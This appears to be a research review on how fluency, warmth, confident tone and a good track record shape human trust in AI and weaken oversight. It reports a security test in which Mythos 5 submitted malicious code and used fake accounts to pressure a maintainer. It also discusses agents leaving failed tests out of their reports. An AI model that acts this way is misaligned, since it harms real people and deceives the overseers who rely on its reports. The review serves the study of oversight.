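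Style alone had no strong effect on perceived moral agency or emotion; its effect depended on the stakes. When nobody's life was at risk, participants tended to trust the warm bot more and credit it with more moral feeling. In life-or-death cases, they credited the competent bot with more moral agency and more feeling, particularly when it accepted a smaller harm to prevent a larger one. A businesslike manner may therefore lead people to think better of a system's morals in the situations where wrongly doing so would be most harmful. But the experiment compared competence with warmth and had no incompetent bot, so it can't show how much competence contributed.

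### Right answers and moral competence

A model's good answers to moral questions may not show that it understands morality. Dillion and colleagues wrote that language models had "in some respects achieved human-level expertise in moral reasoning", as Scientific American reports. Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and colleagues, from Google DeepMind and several universities, urge more caution in *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (*Nature*, February 2026). They distinguish moral performance, the ability to produce morally appropriate outputs, from moral competence, the ability to produce them based on morally relevant considerations. This definition of moral competence is stricter than Myers and Everett's, because a model can give an excellent explanation that had no part in producing its answer.

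The main difficulty Haas and colleagues identify is what they call the facsimile problem, that a model that appears to be reasoning may instead be reproducing patterns from its training text. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues illustrate the point with arithmetic in *Discerning What Matters* (2025). A system that perfectly predicted people's answers to mathematical questions would also reproduce their mistakes, such as the belief that division always makes a number smaller, and nobody would call it good at mathematics. Haas and colleagues add that a moral decision depends on many considerations, some of them not moral, and that a model used around the world will meet people who disagree about what is right. A test with a single list of correct answers will therefore miss many of these considerations and disagreements.

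Haas and colleagues call for both adversarial and confirmatory tests of this kind of competence. One could ask a model to choose between two transplant patients, then change a detail that should not matter, such as the order of the patients in the prompt. If the choice changes, something irrelevant was affecting it. One could then change a detail that should matter, such as a patient's chance of survival, and see whether that affects the choice.

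In a simpler test, Oh and Demberg (2025) found in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that models' answers could change when the labels changed from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". They concluded that earlier findings about the models' moral judgments did not hold up. Newer models may be more consistent, but consistency under relabelling is only a minimum requirement.

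Another method is to ask critical questions about each step of a model's moral argument. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) proposes this on the theory that imitated reasoning should fail when someone questions a particular step. This is a harder test than marking the first answer, but a model could also imitate a good defence, because philosophy books are full of objections and replies. According to the paper, researchers can't yet tell whether a model is reasoning or imitating by looking inside it, because current methods don't confirm that a verdict is based on the morally important facts.

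*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) argues that sceptics have underestimated the models because earlier tests, which used open-ended questions, did not draw out everything the models could do. When leading models wrote marking guides for moral analyses of particular cases, their guides included 83 to 89 per cent of the considerations in guides written by people. This is good evidence that models can identify what matters in a case, but it does not show which of those considerations would govern their choices.

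*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) compared the moral justifications of 13 models with their choices, using a scale of moral development that runs from avoiding punishment, at stage 1, to following universal principles, at stage 6. All 13 models gave justifications mostly at stages 5 and 6, far more often than people do. Some combined these justifications with choices typical of a much lower stage. Since every model sounded principled, an overseer could learn little about which models would choose on principle from how their justifications sounded.

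Even a model that passed all these tests would have shown only competence, because a successful fraudster also has to understand well what honest people expect.

### Stated judgment and conduct in a security test

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was testing how well AI agents could carry out cyberattacks. It gave Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, the task of retrieving a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access and switched off the usual safeguards against hacking. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. AISI (2026) reports that in the most severe case, the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created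 fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The attempt failed, and AISI found no real-world harm. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, then recreated the test in simulation for AISI. They watched the model during the task and separately asked it what it was allowed to do. Mythos 5 often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies, though Mythos 5 was the most prominent case.

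This could mean that the model recognised the harm and acted anyway. But during the task it often reasoned that its targets were simulated, so it may have held a false belief that the direct question did not reveal. In that case, the failure would partly be a mistake about the facts. However, Järviniemi and colleagues judged that the model's reasons for thinking the people were simulated were invalid, which counts against this milder reading. They advise evaluators to treat such conduct as important evidence of misalignment even when a model reasons that it is in a simulation.

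Neither investigation measured whether the model's answers improved anyone's opinion of it, but an overseer who relied on those answers to predict its conduct would often have been wrong. Newer Claude models attacked less. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this was due to better training or to awareness of being tested. If it was awareness, the newer models' good conduct in the test also doesn't reliably predict what they would do outside it.

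## Fluency and confident style as signs of truthfulness

People more readily believe an answer that is grammatical, well organised and free of hesitation, whether or not it is true. Most experiments on the subject measure belief in an answer. Those that also measure trust seldom separate trust in a system's knowledge from trust in its honesty.

### How easy reading becomes a judgment of truth

Psychologists call the ease with which a person takes in a message its processing fluency. A sentence can be easy to take in because the print is sharp, the words are common or the reader has met it before. The reader faintly notices this ease but can't easily tell what caused it. When judging whether the sentence is true, readers tend to assume it was easy because it fitted what they already knew. The same sentence would seem less true in faint print or clumsy prose.

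In 1999 the psychologists Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz tested whether people are more likely to believe statements that are easier to read. They showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" on a white background, in colours that made them easier or harder to read. People judged the harder-to-read statements true about half the time, as they would by guessing, but judged the easier ones true more often. Only the colour of the text varied, so ease of reading must have made the difference. Few people know where Osorno is, though, so most participants would have had little else to base their judgments on.

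Knowledge doesn't always protect people from the effects of fluency. In a 2015 study by Lisa Fazio and colleagues, participants found false statements more believable if they had read them before, even when they knew the right answer. For example, some who could correctly name the short pleated skirt worn by Scotsmen still found it more believable that the skirt is called a sari after reading that it was. Repetition makes a sentence easier to take in, so this looks like a fluency effect. It also resembles the strong form of the halo effect, since these participants had the knowledge to judge the statements correctly. Good prose may have a weaker effect than repetition, but expertise alone is no reason to think an auditor is immune.

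Ease of reading can be a sensible cue to truth. People usually meet a true statement more often than any one of the false alternatives, so a claim that reads easily because it is familiar is more likely to be true. Careful writers may also check both their facts and their sentences. Suppose that half the statements in a company's reports are true, and that 80% of the true statements are clear but only 40% of the false ones. Two-thirds of the clear statements are then true. Now suppose that an AI system writes the reports, that half the statements are still true, and that 99% are clear whether they are true or false. Only half of the clear statements are then true, so readers can no longer use clarity to judge whether a statement is true.

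People can learn to distrust statements that are easy to read. In 2007 the psychologist Christian Unkelbach trained some participants on statements where the easy-to-read ones were mostly false, and told them after each judgment whether it was correct. Afterwards, they tended to judge easy-to-read statements false. They needed that feedback to learn, and overseers often don't get it. An engineer who never finds out which of an agent's reports were misleading can't learn that those reports were as easy to read as the accurate ones.

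Workplace Insight's *ChatGPT produces half-baked answers most of the time* (2024) describes an early study in which researchers at Purdue University put 517 programming questions to ChatGPT and found misinformation in 52 per cent of the answers. People were still inclined to trust ChatGPT because it was polite and articulate. Models now make far fewer programming errors, so readers are right to believe more of what they write, but the remaining wrong answers may be just as articulate.

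### Confident wording

A confident tone, unlike clear print, suggests how sure the writer is. That is useful information if the writer sounds sure only when there are good grounds. If an engineer's colleague always says "I think" when in doubt, the engineer can rely on that colleague's plain "It works". The engineer has much less reason to rely on the same words from a colleague who sounds equally sure of everything.

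Tone bears on honesty more directly than ease of reading does, because a system that presents a guess as settled fact has failed to disclose its uncertainty, which matters even if the guess turns out to be right. The reader can't detect this from the tone alone, since a well-founded answer and a bluff can use the same words.

In a 2024 experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, 404 people answered medical questions, most of them with help from an AI search engine. When its answers began with words such as "I'm not sure, but", people had less confidence in the system, agreed with it less and got more questions right. A more impersonal phrase, "It's not clear, but", had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant. The results don't show whether people thought the hedging system was more honest, because agreement and accuracy measure belief in the answer. They do show that an honest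 admission of doubt can lower users' confidence in a system. Because raters like assertive answers, training on their ratings may teach models to leave such admissions out.

### False health advice from a chatty assistant

In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar tested whether a conversational manner makes people believe false health information. They told 477 participants that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each participant chose one question from a set and received a wrong answer in either a more or a less conversational style. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) gives the example of a claim that ginger can work better than chemotherapy against cancer. Participants then rated the assistant's credibility.

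People trusted the more conversational version more. Liao and Sundar explain this by the negative machine heuristic, a belief that machines are mechanical and can't make subjective judgments or detect emotions. The conversational style made that belief less active. If they are right, the style increased trust by removing a doubt rather than by giving people a reason to believe. The doubt also had little to do with the question, because whether ginger cures cancer doesn't depend on whether a chatbot can detect emotions.

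Every answer in the experiment was wrong, so the experiment can't show whether the conversational style made people worse at telling true advice from false or just more trusting of all advice. The difference matters to overseers because a general rise in trust does no harm while a system is accurate, but a loss of discernment would make errors harder to catch at any level of accuracy.

One group saw only a small icon warning that the information might be wrong, which did not reduce their trust. Two other groups had a button for checking the evidence, which was optional for one group and compulsory for the other. Only people who clicked the button found the answer less credible. Nearly half of those who had a choice clicked it. They may already have been more doubtful than the rest, but that would not apply to people who were required to click.

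The main measure was credibility, which for a health assistant depends largely on whether it seems to know medicine. Participants could find the assistant more credible without thinking it more honest, and the experiment provides no evidence about what they thought the assistant was trying to achieve.

### Warmth when checking is easy

Participants in a similar experiment could look up the answers themselves. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six difficult multiple-choice questions. A chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 offered each participant three right answers and three wrong ones. For the question of which single man-eating animal has killed the most people, the right answer was the Champawat tigress and the chatbot's wrong answer was a mosquito.

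Half of the design concerned style. Yazan and colleagues had the model write each answer neutrally and then rewrite it in a warm style, with emojis, the opening words "Amazing question!" and an offer to explore the topic further. Each participant saw only one of the two styles. The facts and the recommended option stayed the same, so the study comes close to measuring inflation, but its outcome was agreement with the answer rather than a rating of honesty. Participants could use web search or other chatbots, and a browser extension recorded which pages they opened.

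When the chatbot was wrong, the odds that a participant would agree with it were about twice as high in the warm style (*p* = .030, meaning that a difference at least this large would arise about 3 per cent of the time if warmth had no effect). When it was right, the odds were about 1.9 times as high (*p* = .057, just above the usual .05 threshold for significance). Yazan and colleagues stress the result for wrong answers, but the two increases are too similar to show that warmth matters more when a chatbot is wrong. The analysis of all the answers together gave a *p*-value of .077, and warmth had no reliable effect on how many questions people got right. The most likely interpretation, though still uncertain, is that warmth makes people somewhat more willing to agree with a chatbot whether it is right or wrong.

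Warmth also had no clear effect on whether people checked. Checking was mostly habitual. 82 participants consulted websites other than AI tools for all six questions, and 63 did so for none. When Yazan and colleagues asked participants how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot, only seven mentioned its warmth, and four of those saw it as a reason for distrust. Warmth may have influenced the others without their knowing, just as the students did not realize that liking the Belgian instructor had affected their ratings.

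Perceived competence predicted agreement much better than warmth did. After each question, participants rated how difficult they thought it was for the chatbot, which is close to rating its competence on that question. Participants whose difficulty rating was one standard deviation higher had only about one-sixth the odds of agreeing with the chatbot. This held whether the chatbot was right or wrong, so people who doubted its ability were less likely to accept even its correct answers. But participants gave these ratings after choosing their own answers, and some may have rated a question as difficult because they had already rejected the chatbot's answer.

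### Seeming to understand the user

A system can also gain influence by appearing to understand the person it is talking to. Mizrak, Kirgiz and Demirel (2026), in *The Social Intelligence Reliance Halo*, suggest that people infer from "this AI understands my perspective" that "this AI is likely to be accurate", even when its understanding of them is no evidence that it has the facts right. They call this the social intelligence reliance halo. The inference differs in direction from the one in the OmegaAI studies, because here people judge the system's knowledge by its apparent social skill.

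Mizrak and colleagues tested part of the idea on 462 working adults who had recently used generative AI. In each of six rounds, participants answered a question comparing populations, and the AI then recommended the option they had not chosen. For some participants, it first acknowledged their point of view, described their answer as understandable and related its recommendation to their reasoning. Others received the same recommendation without these additions.

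Social touches that made the AI seem to understand people also made it more influential, whether it led them to a wrong answer or a right one. Compared with a plain message, they raised the odds that people would abandon a right answer for the wrong one by a factor of about 1.5, and the odds that people would correct a wrong answer by a factor of 1.8. These two effects did not differ reliably. If 30 per cent of people would have switched after the plain message, about 39 per cent would switch with the first increase and about 44 per cent with the second.

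This is good evidence that the additions together change behaviour, but the halo is still only a proposed explanation. Participants who thought the AI more socially intelligent also rated it as more reliable and gave its conclusions more weight. However, they made all their ratings after the interaction, so someone who had decided that the AI was usually right might have concluded from that that it understood people well. The additions could also have worked without changing anyone's opinion of the AI's accuracy. People dislike admitting a mistake, and an AI that calls their answer understandable makes changing it less embarrassing.

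Mizrak and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment with 410 participants, in which those who credited a language model with more intelligence were more likely to take its advice. Those who credited it with more feelings were not. This is consistent with the study by Yazan and colleagues, in which perceived competence made a large difference. Both results concern advice about facts, where a reader has good reason to care about an AI's intelligence but little reason to care about its feelings. The pattern might be different for questions about an AI's honesty or values, which neither experiment included.

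### A polite chatbot and a trusted scientist

A pleasant style does not always make people more credulous. In *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin gave 196 students, 125 of them at a military academy, a quiz of 30 hard questions. One group had no help. The others had a simulated chatbot, either polite or neutral in tone, which was right on 21 questions and wrong on nine. Asked who designed Hearst Castle, for example, the chatbot might name the real architect, Julia Morgan, or an invented Italian immigrant called Giancarlo Fabbroni.

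Pak and colleagues separated how well the students could tell right answers from wrong ones from how readily they accepted any answer. Students with the polite chatbot were modestly better at telling right answers from wrong ones and somewhat slower to accept the chatbot's answers. Pak and colleagues had expected a result like this, and suggest that a blunt or neutral tone may make people feel less able to manage alone, and so more dependent on the chatbot.

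Awkward wording, rather than politeness, could explain the result. Pak and colleagues had AI tools rewrite the neutral answers politely, and some of the rewrites were stilted. One began "With respect, Julia Morgan", and the polite answer about Fabbroni ended by saying that his role "warrants polite further inquiry". Such phrases may have made the answers harder to read or suggested uncertainty, and either effect would lower belief. If so, the experiment would support the theory of processing fluency rather than contradict it.

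The students also learned after every question whether they had been right, unlike people who use a chatbot to find out something they don't know. Nearly a third of the chatbot's answers were wrong, so the students soon had reason to be careful. They rated its expertise and their trust in it, but not its honesty. Older research on politeness is also mixed. Pak and colleagues describe a 2004 flight-simulator study in which people trusted polite but unreliable automation about as much as rude but reliable automation. Later studies did not consistently find a benefit from politeness.

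There is also evidence that people prefer a human source. In one experiment, 1,059 people evaluated information about nanoparticles in sunscreen from either a scientist or an AI chatbot. They rated the scientist as more trustworthy and the scientist's information as more credible. The researchers had predicted the reverse, on the theory that people see machines as impartial. Their definition of trustworthiness included integrity and goodwill as well as expertise, so this study comes closer to measuring judgments of character than the quiz experiments do. Dolan (2026), in *People trust human nurses more than AI*, reports a similar preference in health advice, though the advice itself often mattered more than who gave it. People in that study also found advice more credible when it matched their expectations.

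Both results are compatible with an effect of style. People may generally trust chatbots less than scientists and still trust an articulate chatbot more than a clumsy one. Overseers who choose between two versions of the same model are comparing one chatbot with another, and a general suspicion of machines would lower both ratings without helping them judge which version is more truthful.

Another experiment is harder to reconcile with a strong effect of fluency. Participants read texts by people and by a language model, and rated the model's texts as clearer and more engaging, but not as more competent or trustworthy. So readers can notice that a text is easy to read without trusting its author more. But the experiment measured average ratings of ordinary informative text, so fluency might still affect how readers judge a particular doubtful claim.

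### From a believable answer to an honest author

An overseer who finds an answer more believable because of its style, and then thinks well of the system's values, has made two further assumptions. The first is that the system gave the answer because it had reason to think it was true, rather than because the answer would please or was easy to produce. The second is that the system would be just as candid on other tasks and when nobody was checking. Fluent prose is not evidence for either assumption, but an overseer who already believes the answer may not examine them.

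The theory of processing fluency also applies better to false statements than to omissions. In the refund case, every sentence of the agent's report was true, so good prose could only make the engineer believe true things. The harm came from leaving out the failed test, and a missing sentence can't be easy or hard to read. Fluency could still do damage if a smooth, well-ordered report made the engineer feel that nothing was missing. None of these experiments tested that, because their chatbots misled people with wrong answers rather than incomplete ones.

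Research on persuasion comes closest to testing trust in a dishonest system. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans talk with a language model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The researchers instructed the model to argue for or against the theory and allowed it to lie. People who heard the case for the conspiracy rated the model as more informative and collaborative than those who heard the case against it, and afterwards reported greater trust in AI.

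Their trust was a poor guide to honesty, since it was higher among people the model had tried to mislead. Style probably doesn't explain this, because the model could be fluent whether it argued for or against an idea. People may simply prefer a partner who supports an idea they find intriguing to one who criticizes it. Also, the trust measured was trust in AI generally, which mixes confidence in its knowledge and in its intentions.

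All of these participants were lay people or students, most of them judging an answer for their own use. The explicit criteria that professional overseers apply should help them judge accuracy separately from presentation, but one study suggests that the criteria are not enough. People in the study evaluated the output of language models over several rounds, and they often confused correctness with relevance, consistency and other qualities that they were supposed to judge separately. As the tasks became denser and checking became more burdensome, they relied more on surface cues and accepted well-presented wrong answers as credible.

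## How a good track record reduces checking

An engineer may check a coding agent's first few reports against the test log, find nothing wrong, and stop checking. If the agent then leaves a failed test out of its fiftieth report, the engineer won't notice, even if the report is badly written. Psychologists studied lapses of this kind long before language models, mostly in pilots and other people who supervise automatic equipment. Their studies measured whether people checked a machine's output and whether they followed it when it was wrong, but seldom whether they thought the machine was honest.

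### Automation bias and complacency

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. It can lead to errors of omission, in which someone misses a problem because the machine didn't point it out, and errors of commission, in which someone follows a machine's wrong instruction without verifying it, or despite evidence against it. In the refund case, an engineer who never learns of the failed test because the report doesn't mention it makes an error of omission. The engineer would have made an error of commission if the agent had recommended releasing the code and the engineer had done so even though the log showed the failed test.

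Skitka's NASA report *Automation* describes an experiment with 80 students in a simple flight simulator. They used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching gauges and a map, and had to press a button whenever a gauge went into the red or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half also had an aid that announced these events and gave instructions for responding. It failed to announce 6 of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction at 6 others. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always right.

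Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 0.18. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, although the correct information was on the same screen. The aid still helped overall, because students with it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for the others.

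In a second experiment, with 144 students, Skitka tried several remedies. Students working in pairs made about as many errors as those working alone. Telling students that they must verify every instruction made no clear difference, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to the display. Students who learned about both types of error and how to avoid them followed fewer wrong instructions (2.59 out of 6, compared with 3.84 after the usual training) but missed just as many unannounced events. A forewarned person can check a wrong instruction, but an omission like the one in the refund report gives them nothing to check.

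Complacency means watching an automated system too little to catch its failures. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) concluded in their research review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and their manual work competes with the automated task for attention. Checking a reliable machine is easy to neglect because checks rarely find anything. If a machine fails once in 200 times, someone who checks every time will find nothing wrong in 199 of those checks. Planting known errors can make checks more rewarding.

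People seem to become less vigilant simply because a machine is doing the work, not only because it is reliable. According to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, people in one experiment detected more failures when a machine was less reliable, but still fewer than people doing the task by hand. *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* suggests this is because people tend to choose whatever takes the least mental effort, and accepting a machine's answer is easier than working one out.

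### How a better agent can leave more misreports undetected

If checking falls faster than an agent improves, more of its errors can get through. Suppose a weak agent misreports 100 of 1,000 tasks and its overseer checks a random 60 per cent of the reports. A better agent misreports only 50, but the overseer checks only 10 per cent. If every check of a misreport catches it, about 40 of the weak agent's misreports get through, compared with about 45 of the better agent's.

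| | Weak agent | Better agent |
|---|---|---|
| Misreports | 100 | 50 |
| Reports checked | 600 | 100 |
| Misreports caught | 60 | 5 |
| Misreports undetected | 40 | 45 |

If *N* is the number of tasks, *m* the misreport rate and *c* the share of reports checked, the number of undetected misreports is

$$U = N\,m\,(1-c)$$

Replacing agent 1 with agent 2 on the same number of tasks increases this number when

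$$\frac{1-c_2}{1-c_1} > \frac{m_1}{m_2}$$

Undetected misreports increase only if the unchecked share of reports grows by a larger factor than the misreport rate shrinks. Here the unchecked share grows from 40 to 90 per cent, a factor of 2.25, while the misreport rate only halves. The overseer could have reduced checking to 20 per cent and still had only 40 undetected misreports. If the overseer had been checking less than half of the weak agent's reports, undetected misreports couldn't have increased, because the unchecked share couldn't have doubled.

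Doing 500 fewer checks may be worth five more undetected misreports. It is less worthwhile if the company also gives the better agent more important work, because each misreport then does more damage.

The result also depends on how good the checks are. If each check of a misreport has a probability *d* of catching it, the formula becomes *N m* (1 − *c d*), so the better the checks are, the more misreports overseers miss by skipping them. With *d* at one half, the weak agent leaves 70 misreports undetected and the better agent leaves about 48. The better agent leaves more undetected than the weak one only if checks catch more than about 91 per cent of the misreports they cover.

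Reduced checking can also make an agent look better than it is. The number of misreports caught falls twelvefold, from 60 to 5, although the agent misreports only half as often. An overseer who divides the number caught by the number of checks will get the right rates, 10 per cent and 5 per cent. But one who remembers only how many misreports were caught may conclude that the agent has become far more reliable, or even that it has become more honest, and check it even less.

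### Wrong answers in place of "I don't know"

People who accept a machine's answer may also stop asking whether they know enough to answer at all. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 participants. Each participant was asked six hard questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them. Some participants had access to AI advice, which was almost always wrong because the researchers chose details that online texts rarely mention.

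In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36 per cent of the time, compared with 6 per cent for people with access to it. In a replication, the figures were 44 and 3 per cent. When no money was at stake, people without AI got 27.5 per cent of the questions right and people with it got 9.2 per cent, so some people with AI must have given up correct answers they would otherwise have reached. In the one experiment that measured confidence, it averaged 29.6 out of 100 without AI and 75.9 with it.

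In three of the experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. Payment made people more careful. They asked for advice on about 4.5 to 4.9 of the six questions, compared with 5.3 to 5.4 without payment, and the share of right answers among people with AI rose from 7–11 per cent to 14–17 per cent.

Payment did much less to bring back "I don't know" answers. In the first of the three experiments, it had no clear effect on people with AI, who declined to answer about 2 per cent of the time. When a reminder of the payment appeared with every question, they declined 7 or 8 per cent of the time, far below the 39 to 41 per cent among paid participants without AI. It made little difference whether people asked for the advice or saw it automatically. In the experiment that measured confidence, paid participants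 averaged 37.7 without AI and 73.5 with it. Based on the shares of right, wrong and declined answers in that experiment, people with AI would have lost an average of about 38 cents over the six questions, compared with about 8 cents for people without it.

These experiments don't directly test the effect of a track record, because participants had no previous experience of this AI and didn't know its name. They may have relied on their experience of other systems, which could be reasonable. When Marcoccia and colleagues put the questions to several leading models, all of them failed on the hardest one but often got the others right. Nobody has yet tested whether people stop answering "I don't know" as readily when the advice is usually correct. The experiments also don't show whether people trusted the AI, mistook its fluency for knowledge or found it easier to commit to an answer once they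 had one. They measured answers and confidence but didn't ask whether people thought the AI was honest.

### Physicians given flawed advice

Professional training gives only partial protection. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 in which researchers asked 44 physicians in Pakistan to diagnose six invented cases. The physicians had all completed a 20-hour course on AI that included evaluating its output critically. They could choose whether to consult suggestions from ChatGPT, running GPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put serious errors into the suggestions for three of the cases. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70 per cent of the participants consulted ChatGPT.

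Physicians with error-free suggestions scored 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, and those with partly flawed suggestions scored 73.3 per cent. Their first-choice diagnoses were right in 90.5 and 76.1 per cent of cases, respectively. Both groups had sound advice on three of the six cases, so the gap on the flawed cases was probably about twice as large as these averages suggest. Because no group worked without AI, the trial can't show whether bad advice made physicians worse than they would have been alone, or only deprived them of the help the other group received.

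An experiment by Dratsch and colleagues comes closer to testing a track record. As *Augmentation or erosion* describes it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. Among the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent. The experiment had no group that saw wrong suggestions from the start, so we can't tell how much the ten correct ones contributed to the drop in accuracy.

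Physicians were more discriminating in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026). Forty-six physicians working in dermatology answered 16 questions each. For every question, they gave their own answer, saw an AI system's answer with its sources, and then gave a final answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. When a physician was right and the AI was wrong, the physician kept the right answer about 65 per cent of the time. Committing to an answer first may have made them harder to sway. The study had no comparison group that simply reconsidered its answers, so some of the improvement may have come from a second look at the question.

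The physicians did some checking, because they had to judge whether each source supported the AI's answer. When the AI was wrong and they saw no support for its answer, they kept their own correct answer in 23 of 25 cases. When they thought at least one source supported the wrong answer, they kept their own in only 8 of 23. Opening a source doesn't guarantee that an overseer will catch an error, and may make the error more convincing.

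Telling people which answers to doubt can help. In a follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians received advice from ChatGPT-5.1 that was flawed in three of six cases. Some also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a coloured rating of the advice based on the judgments of three other models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest. The ratings may have made them check more carefully or simply shown them which advice was flawed.

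All of these studies measured physicians' answers, and none shows what the physicians thought of the AI's honesty. Most of the physicians had no reason to suspect the AI of anything worse than a mistake.

### Coding agents in daily use

People who use coding agents also give them more freedom over time. A 2026 study examined Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which at the time asked for permission before each action unless the user changed the settings. According to Blockchain News, new users let the agent approve all its own actions in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users who had completed about 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent.

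But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. People who no longer approve every step may watch the work as a whole and step in when something looks wrong. They may also give the agent harder tasks, which go wrong more often. The figures don't show how many harmful actions either group missed.

Anthropic interprets the gradual change as steadily growing trust. It adds in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026, as reprinted by The Greek Courier) that some users may just have been adjusting the product to suit their preferences. The Decoder also mentions more ambitious tasks and product improvements as possible reasons the agent worked longer without stopping.

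Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 per cent of the agent's requests for permission but rejected 39 per cent of its plans. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that nobody read them. The rejected plans show that users examined some of the agent's work, perhaps because a plan contains more that they might disagree with.

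Anthropic had a research company test whether 1,053 paid professional testers would notice a dangerous request. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced one request. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

People may have become less watchful after a run of harmless requests, but fatigue would produce the same decline. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than an ordinary user. Anthropic published the results to support a change to its product, and since August 2026 an automated check has replaced most of these requests by default on several of its plans.

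### Saving effort and trusting a system's honesty

An overseer can stop checking a system's reports without forming any opinion of its honesty. If checking a report takes an engineer five minutes and catching a misreport saves an hour, checking is worth the time only when more than one report in twelve is misleading. The weak agent in the earlier example misreports one task in ten, so its reports are worth checking, but the better agent's aren't, because it misreports only one in twenty. An engineer who suspects that the remaining misreports are deliberate could make the same decision as one who thinks they are accidents, if both expect the same amount of harm.

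People can rely too much on a machine even when they don't overestimate it. The students in Skitka's study estimated that the aid announced about 81 per cent of events, when the true figure was 94 per cent, yet they missed events that it didn't announce. Those who said the aid let them offload responsibility tended to make more errors. This is a correlation, but it fits the idea that people had handed the job to the aid rather than decided that it deserved their confidence.

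People's beliefs about a machine probably affect how they check it too. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites research in which people who trusted a machine more monitored it less effectively. But trusting such a machine mostly means believing it works, so this is weak evidence about judgments of honesty.

A researcher could separate these explanations by making checks quicker for some overseers and asking all of them to rate the agent's honesty. If quicker checks led people to check more but left their honesty ratings unchanged, the effort of checking would be the more likely reason they had neglected it before. The closest evidence comes from the payments in the film experiments, which made people rely on the AI somewhat less. This suggests that part of the original reliance came from a lack of effort or care. But without honesty ratings, the experiments can't show whether participants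 also came to think differently of the AI.

### Algorithm aversion

Visible errors can lead people to make the opposite mistake and reject a machine that would have helped them. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey called this algorithm aversion in a 2015 paper. In five experiments, participants saw forecasts by a statistical model, a person, both or neither, then chose whether their pay would depend on the model's future forecasts or the person's. Those who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it do better than the person. Participants lost confidence in the model faster than in a person who made the same mistake.

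This is compatible with the research on automation bias because the situations differ. The forecasting participants saw how each forecast turned out and made a deliberate choice between two forecasters. Someone who supervises a machine alongside other work may never learn of its failures and has to make an effort not to accept its output. People can also depend on a machine they distrust, as Skitka's students did when they underestimated the aid and still followed its wrong instructions.

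Algorithm aversion could put a candid agent at a disadvantage. Suppose two coding agents each fail one test in 200, but only one reports its failure. An engineer who doesn't open the logs will see a mistake from the honest agent and none from the other. If engineers react to visible mistakes as the forecasting participants did, they will lose confidence in the honest agent and may give its work to the other one.

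## Persuasive explanations and trust in wrong answers

An overseer who checks an AI system's answer often starts with the system's own explanation. A useful explanation makes right answers more believable and wrong ones less so. But a language model can write a fluent justification for almost any answer, so its explanations may make all its answers more believable. Most experiments on this effect test whether lay people accept an answer. A few also ask how honest or biased people think the system is.

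### A test for explanations

Suppose a coding agent says that 100 software changes are safe to release, and is right about 80 of them. Without explanations, an engineer accepts 60 of the 80 safe changes (75 per cent) and 10 of the 20 unsafe ones (50 per cent). With explanations, the engineer accepts 72 of the safe changes (90 per cent) and 13 of the unsafe ones (65 per cent). Acceptance rises by 15 percentage points in both groups, so the engineer trusts the agent more but is no better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

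If *a*<sub>R</sub> is the share of right answers that people accept and *a*<sub>W</sub> the share of wrong ones, their ability to tell them apart is roughly

$$D = a_R - a_W$$

An explanation passes the test if it raises *D*, that is, if it increases acceptance of right answers more than acceptance of wrong ones.

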